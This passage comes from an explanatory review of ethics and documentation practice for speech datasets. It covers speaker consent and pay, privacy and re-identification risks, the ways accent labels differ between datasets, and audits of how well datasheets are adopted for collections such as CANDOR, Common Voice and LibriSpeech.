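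Each participant received $15 for recording about 250 sentences, which Maltais and colleagues call a fair rate in Nigeria. For Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, that is roughly one hour of finished audio per person. The work must have taken longer, since participants had to read each sentence, record it on their phones and send it through the messaging app Telegram. An hourly rate based on working time would be easier to compare with labour standards. Translators on the same project earned $0.50 per sentence, about eight times the speakers' rate, though translating a sentence takes more time and skill than reading it aloud.

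Local coordinators found speakers mostly through their own universities, communities, families and close friends. This is a practical way to reach people who speak a particular language, but it can be hard to refuse a relative or a senior colleague, so the consent form alone can't show that speakers agreed freely. It would help to know whether someone other than the coordinator explained the form and whether people could drop out without the coordinator finding out.

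Consent to speech translation research is more specific than consent to "research", but it doesn't obviously cover a commercial dictation product or a synthetic voice. A ban on re-identification wouldn't prevent either use. To match the WSDM standard, the licence would have to limit users to the purposes the speakers agreed to.

### How consent records thin out

*CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 speech collections in 17 languages for research on dysarthria. It has 2,057 speakers classed as dysarthric and 19,538 healthy speakers for comparison.

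For most of the collections, the institution that made the recordings obtained consent under its own ethics approval. CANDOR's register lists the institution responsible for each collection and the agreement under which it shared the data, but not the consent procedure. Muller and colleagues hold individual consent records for only a small subset of the collections, and they say they can't independently establish that everyone consented. They also note that approval for the original study doesn't automatically authorise other researchers to pool the recordings or release models trained on them. They rely on the original institutions for that authorisation.

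The consent form for UGAkan, a collection in the Ghanaian language Akan, limits use of the recordings to training a speech recognition model, but the collection's open licence has no such limit. A developer who reads only the licence could use the recordings to build a synthetic voice, which the licence allows but the speakers did not agree to.

CANDOR also includes clips of French and German speakers with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a degenerative nerve disease, taken from broadcast documentaries. Muller and colleagues have no agreement with the broadcasters or the speakers. They don't redistribute the clips, but they use them to test systems and create artificial training data. All three French dysarthric speakers in the register come from broadcasts like these.

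Of the 31 collections with dysarthric speakers, 19 forbid redistribution, and these contain 86% of the dysarthric speakers. This restriction limits who can obtain the recordings, but we can infer little from it about what the speakers agreed to.

Muller and colleagues have published the gaps in their records for CANDOR, while the creators of TEDI datasets that drew on existing collections mostly didn't mention consent at all. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that CANDOR is worse than other pooled datasets. Any audit that rewards or penalises creators for what they disclose risks making those who report gaps look worse than those who report nothing.

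The team also found that its safeguards had failed. It had generated artificial Portuguese speech using the voices of 367 people, 347 of whom came from a collection whose licence forbids sharing adapted versions. CANDOR's policy is not to make adaptations from such collections at all, but its automatic check didn't cover whether a licence allowed them. The team has kept the artificial speech private, so it hasn't broken the licence, and has since added the missing check.

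Voice cloning illustrates why the scope of consent matters. According to Agnew and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang describes harms from speech generators, including cloning voice actors, imitating dead people and faking recordings of public figures.

### Where the requirements conflict

The personal details that developers need for fairness tests also make speakers easier to identify. Muller and colleagues tested this on three collections, each with recordings of a single person, using speaker recognition software, which judges whether two recordings have the same voice. When the software searched among about 2,300 speakers, only 2% to 14% of its matches were correct for two of the people, and 82% were correct for the third. When they narrowed the search to a single candidate, nearly all matches were correct.

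Metadata can narrow the search in just this way. A country, a medical condition, the name of a clinic and a date may each be harmless, but together they can identify a patient to anyone with access to the clinic's records. For the people in these very small collections, Muller and colleagues therefore publish only the language and the type of condition. (A complete ban on biometric identification would have prevented them from running this test, so a licence should make an exception for measuring privacy risks.)

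The collections in CANDOR have missing or inconsistent metadata on age and sex, so researchers can't compare results by these characteristics across the whole dataset. For several collections, someone had to infer the speakers' sex from their voices instead of using the speakers' own descriptions.

One compromise is to publish broad categories, such as ten-year age bands, and give approved researchers access to the rest. The augmented datasheet has a question about data that creators hold privately but share on request. Creators could also run the tests themselves and publish error rates for each group. This works well for groups of several hundred people, but publishing the rate for a group of one would reveal that person's error rate.

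Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details from both the transcript and the audio, as in CORAAL. In many datasets, only the transcript is redacted, so anyone who plays the recording can still hear the name or address. Training a recogniser on such data also teaches it to skip names that speakers say.

Cutting the audio solves both problems but removes speech that some applications need. A prescription phone line, for instance, has to recognise names, addresses and drug names, which a careful redactor would remove from recordings of real calls. Its designers could ask volunteers to read invented names and addresses instead, but they would then be using read speech for the part of the call where errors matter most.

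Redaction also leaves the voice itself intact. Muller and colleagues cite a 2023 study of more than 3,800 people with speech disorders, in which speaker recognition software had an average equal error rate of 0.89%. When the software was set to make false matches and missed matches at the same rate, each occurred in less than 1% of the relevant comparisons on average. Disguising the voice is an alternative, but Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reported in 2023 that such techniques had limited success or made the speech much worse. Newer methods may do better.

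Removing data on request is simple until others download the dataset. The creator then has to pass on the request and trust them to comply. Removal is harder still when datasets are built from other datasets. LibriVox was the source for 13 of the datasets that Agnew and colleagues audited, so a volunteer who recorded for LibriVox and wanted to withdraw might need help from 13 separate teams. Very few of the datasets in TEDI documented even basic maintenance, such as a process for removing records.

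Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is harder still, because deleting the recording doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights. Muller and colleagues removed three subsets of recordings from CANDOR after training a model on them. The subsets contributed 278 of the model's roughly one million training examples, and the team had already used that model as the starting point for six others. The only sure way to remove the examples' influence would be to retrain all seven models without them, which is expensive for so small a share of the data.

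The agreement for the Speech Accessibility Project, CANDOR's largest collection, treats trained models as research results rather than data if they contain no more than a trivial portion of the recordings. Recipients may keep using research results after the agreement ends. Muller and colleagues would therefore test whether a model can reproduce its training recordings before releasing it, though they haven't released any so far. Consent forms should tell speakers whether a removal request will cover existing copies and models or only future use.

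## What happens when the datasheet is applied

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues applied their 28 questions to five popular datasets: LibriSpeech, Common Voice, CORAAL, VoxPopuli and WHAM. VoxPopuli consists of speeches from the European Parliament. WHAM mixes speech with background noise so that developers can train software to separate them. The researchers hadn't made any of the five datasets, so they answered each question as well as they could from what the creators had published. They released the results as worked examples.

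### Gaps in five well-known datasets

The researchers found the number of hours for all five datasets, although the figure in the Common Voice paper was out of date because volunteers keep adding recordings. Later figures also go out of date. Hutiri and colleagues listed 32,121 hours in 2025, while the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* gives 36,000. A datasheet for Common Voice therefore has to state which release it covers.

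A dataset's total hours can also mislead, even when the figure is correct. VoxPopuli has about 400,000 hours of audio, but according to *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), only about 1,800 hours have transcripts. English has 543 transcribed hours, Estonian has three and Lithuanian has two. The augmented datasheet has a question about how much of the speech has transcripts, so a developer hoping to build an Estonian recogniser could quickly spot the shortage.

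Much of the other information was missing:

- Only some creators explained why they chose their speakers. CORAAL's did, while LibriSpeech's simply wanted an English dataset.
- VoxPopuli's creators didn't explain how they selected recordings from the large pool available online, or how they trained the annotators who transcribed some of them.
- The creators of LibriSpeech, Common Voice and VoxPopuli didn't standardise the recording equipment or document exactly what each speaker used.
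- None of the creators documented whether the recordings contained highly emotional or sensitive speech, though audiobooks and parliamentary debates may well contain both.
- Only CORAAL's creators clearly specified what they had redacted.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A Victorian novel is unlikely to contain a living person's address, and politicians speak in parliament for the record. CORAAL has long personal interviews, so it probably needed redaction the most.

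Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by listening to the recordings. For their audit, Agnew and colleagues listened to samples from several datasets and noticed that Common Voice clips often contained background noise, including keyboard clicks as volunteers stopped recording. A recogniser could learn those clicks along with the speech. But nobody can reliably tell by listening which microphone a speaker used or how much training an annotator had. The dataset's creators may know these details, but if they never wrote them down, the information may be lost.

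Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues conclude that creators need to supply the missing answers themselves. The trial supports this, but no creators filled in datasheets for their own datasets during the trial. It therefore doesn't show how long the work takes or whether creators understand the questions in the same way.

### Three definitions of accent

The most useful finding of the trial was that three of the datasets define accents differently. This matters because developers often need to combine datasets to get enough speakers from smaller groups. For example, *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of speech models on Common Voice in which the "other" gender category had between 8 and 86 speakers, depending on the language. Someone studying a rare accent could face the same shortage and might want to merge all recordings labelled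 with that accent.

| Dataset | How speakers or recordings get an accent label | How the label can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Speakers describe their own accent in a free-text field | Two people with the same accent may describe it differently or leave the field blank |
| VoxPopuli | The creators use the speaker's country of origin | People from one country can have very different accents |
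| LibriSpeech | The creators use the accuracy of a standard-English recogniser | A bad microphone can look like an accent, and an accent the recogniser handles well can go unnoticed |

A woman who moved from Poland to Glasgow as a small child might write "Glaswegian" on Common Voice. She would count as Polish under VoxPopuli's rule. Under LibriSpeech's, she would count as accented only if the recogniser struggled with her speech, and the label wouldn't identify the accent. A developer who merged all the recordings labelled "Polish" would get her voice from VoxPopuli but miss it in the other two datasets.

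LibriSpeech sorts recordings by one recogniser's error rate, which also makes its labels a poor basis for studying the error rates of other recognisers. Suppose 100 people with the same accent each record the same number of words. The labelling software transcribes 60 of them well and 40 badly, so it labels only those 40 as accented. A developer then tests a new system, which has an error rate of 5% for the 60 and 30% for the 40. The system's true error rate for this accent is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, but a developer who relies on the labels will report 30%.

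Renaming the labels to match won't fix this. A developer could compare groups within each dataset and keep the results separate, or have people who know the accents relabel a sample from all three under a single definition. The developer would at least learn of the mismatch from the answers to the datasheet's question about how creators defined and identified their groups. But the datasheet doesn't prescribe a common definition, so two complete datasheets may only show that the datasets don't match.

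### Limits the authors concede, and a test of the general datasheet

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the questions mostly from a researcher's point of view, and they used the literature review to find problems that other practitioners had run into. They also cannot control how people use the datasheet, and they do not expect it to settle ethical disputes. Their example is emotion recognition software, which might help people understand and express their feelings. But training it requires annotators to judge how somebody feels, which can lead to biased or pseudoscientific conclusions.

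The researchers' point of view matters because speakers may want something different. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project in which speech researchers who stutter collected recordings from the online stuttering community. Community members pushed for a public release, whereas earlier work on speech and neurological disorders had called for strict security. LGBTQ speakers might have good reason to choose the opposite, since public recordings could help people target them. (Even a gender label can out a non-binary speaker.)

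Sheppard and colleagues therefore want the community to help decide a project's goals, what kind of speech to record and who can use the recordings. Each speaker would also have a say over their own recordings. They haven't tested this conceptual framework, but it would give speakers a role in decisions that dataset creators can otherwise make alone and then document.

The FAccT researchers recruited no users and ran no experiments, so we don't know whether reading an augmented datasheet changes what a developer does. The nearest evidence is Boyd's *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data* (2021), which is about the general datasheet. According to Reid and Williams, Boyd had machine learning practitioners reflect on the ethics of problematic datasets and found that datasheets were beneficial.

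Boyd's study makes it more plausible that a speech datasheet would help too. Documentation may matter even more for speech, because a developer can skim a page of text but has to listen to audio. However, the study came before the 28 added questions, and developers who notice a problem in a study might still use a convenient dataset at work.

People also have to read the documentation. One practitioner told Reid and Williams about working with a popular dataset for some time before noticing, by listening, that all the voices were North American. This was explicit in the dataset's paper. A datasheet might have made it easier to find, but the practitioner would still have had to read the datasheet.

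### What practitioners need and what they get

Reid and Williams sorted practitioners into four roles. "Chefs" make datasets to a specification, "diners" order them from commercial suppliers, "scavengers" look for free ones, and "hoarders" store recordings in case they become useful. Scavengers depend heavily on public documentation because they have no supplier to ask.

Reid and Williams listed 41 pieces of information in seven categories and checked the documentation of nine datasets for them, to see what such people would find. The datasets included Common Voice, LibriSpeech and a small collection of spoken digits.

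| Information | Datasets that had it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Total hours of speech | 9 |
| Licence | 9 |
| Speakers' gender | 8 |
| Speakers' accent | 2 |
| Speakers' age | 1 |
| Speakers' nationality | 1 |
| Recording environment, stated explicitly | 1 |
| Dialect | 0 |
| Speakers' education | 0 |

The figure for gender is generous because it includes a dataset with a single speaker and two for which the information was in the accompanying paper. Only one of the three datasets with transcribed spontaneous speech had a description of how the annotators transcribed it.

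Creators can report hours and licences without knowing anything about the speakers, but someone usually has to ask the speakers about their accent, age or education. That may be why these details are often missing.

The table covers only nine datasets, chosen for their variety, so we shouldn't read it as an estimate for speech datasets in general. The interview sample was also small, with 13 practitioners. Ten were men, eight lived in the United States or Australia, and Reid and Williams found the practitioners through professional networks, referrals and code-sharing sites. They call the study exploratory and planned a larger survey to check the results.

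Reid and Williams welcome the augmented datasheet as a step towards a single format, but think it is not enough by itself. This is their own assessment, not their interviewees'. The interviews took place before the datasheet was available, so they can be evidence that practitioners had the problems it addresses, but not that it solves them.

They propose three additions: software that writes descriptions automatically, shared categories for things like accents and recording environments, and incentives for completing the documentation. Shared categories would help with the Glasgow example, provided that creators also agreed on how to assign them. But such categories may be hard to introduce, because people tend to copy what already exists. One practitioner had reused the structure of a well-known dataset without much thought.

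### Automation and incentives

The case for automation is strongest for datasets that already exist. One interviewee pointed out that nobody can listen to 100,000 hours of recordings. Listening to them all would take 34 years at eight hours a day with no days off. Reid and Williams suggest using models to estimate speakers' gender, age and accent, but admit that the results would probably be less accurate. They also warn that such models have ethically dubious uses, including predictive policing.

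Because Gebru and colleagues advise against automating datasheets, Reid and Williams propose a compromise in which creators reflect while making a dataset and software helps when an existing dataset is inadequately documented.

That seems reasonable, but the risk depends on what the software is describing. Counting words and measuring sampling rates is fairly safe, while estimating who somebody is from their voice is much riskier, as LibriSpeech's accent labels show.

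Mozilla announced datasheets for Common Voice in *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* because users had asked for them. According to Common Voice's *cv datasheets*, the team now generates drafts from a template and each language's metadata, then gives them to community members to edit. The editors don't have to copy out numbers and can work on the parts that require knowledge of the language. The process could still fail if a busy volunteer accepts the draft unchanged.

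As incentives, Reid and Williams suggest that journals require complete documentation for publication and that platforms require it for uploading a dataset. In 2023 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets and models, displayed datasheets but didn't require them, and many were blank. Common Voice's datasheet didn't explain how the creators chose the material and had no section on limitations.

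However, standard fields don't guarantee clear answers. Effect AI (2026) published a dataset of English sentences on Mozilla Data Collective, a newer platform for sharing data. The restrictions field on its page reads "No Restrictions Provided", which could mean that there are none or that nobody filled in the field. The page lists the task as speech synthesis, but the description mentions speech recognition. It also lists a ban on identifying the speakers alongside a public-domain licence that places no conditions on users. Even if a platform requires an entry in every field, someone has to check that the entries are consistent.

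### Later audits and signs of adoption

In their *Sound Check* audit of 175 audio datasets, Agnew and colleagues report the languages of 77 speech datasets. Sixty-one had one language, including 50 in English and seven in Mandarin. Another 16 had between two and 30 languages, and two had more than 50. These counts add up to 79, so at least one figure must be slightly off, but English dominates either way.

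They also examined nine representative audio datasets more closely and found none that documented speakers' race, ethnicity or disability. They recorded that Common Voice had no information on accents, but Reid and Williams had recorded that it did. The two teams looked at different releases, and they may also have defined documentation differently. To make answers more consistent, Hutiri and colleagues later limited auditors using TEDI to the answers "not applicable", "no", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification".

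Agnew and colleagues responded to the poor documentation with a datasheet for all kinds of audio. It builds on the general datasheet and the 2023 speech datasheet, and adds questions about content, representation, the origin of the data, consent and copyright. This suggests that other researchers have found the 28 questions worth extending, but it isn't evidence that dataset creators answer them.

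Five short searches in late 2026, four of a preprint server and one of the wider web, found no speech dataset released with a completed augmented datasheet, apart from the authors' own five examples. The searches may have missed some, since creators may keep a completed datasheet in a code repository, answer the questions in an appendix without naming the template, or use it only inside a company. Other papers cite the paper, including *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024), but a citation doesn't show that anyone completed the datasheet.

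Some recent datasets include much of the same information anyway. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes ten hours of read speech in isiXhosa, a South African language, by four men and four women. The dataset's documentation covers the number of words, the topics, the speakers' ages and education, the use of personal recording devices, and occasional switches into English for the names of organisations. These details match several of the 28 questions, though the creators may have included them for other reasons.

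*Swivuriso* (2025), a dataset of about 3,000 hours in seven South African languages, shows why the exact wording of such questions matters. Its isiZulu part has 59,115 clips from 482 speakers. People aged 60 or over recorded 715 of these clips (1.2%), or roughly six hours of speech at the average clip length of about 31 seconds. The published table gives the number of clips for each age group, but not the number of speakers. Six older people could have recorded an average number of clips each, or one person could have recorded them all. A developer testing how well a system works for older isiZulu speakers would need to know which. The augmented datasheet includes a question that covers this, about how many hours, speakers and words there are of each type.
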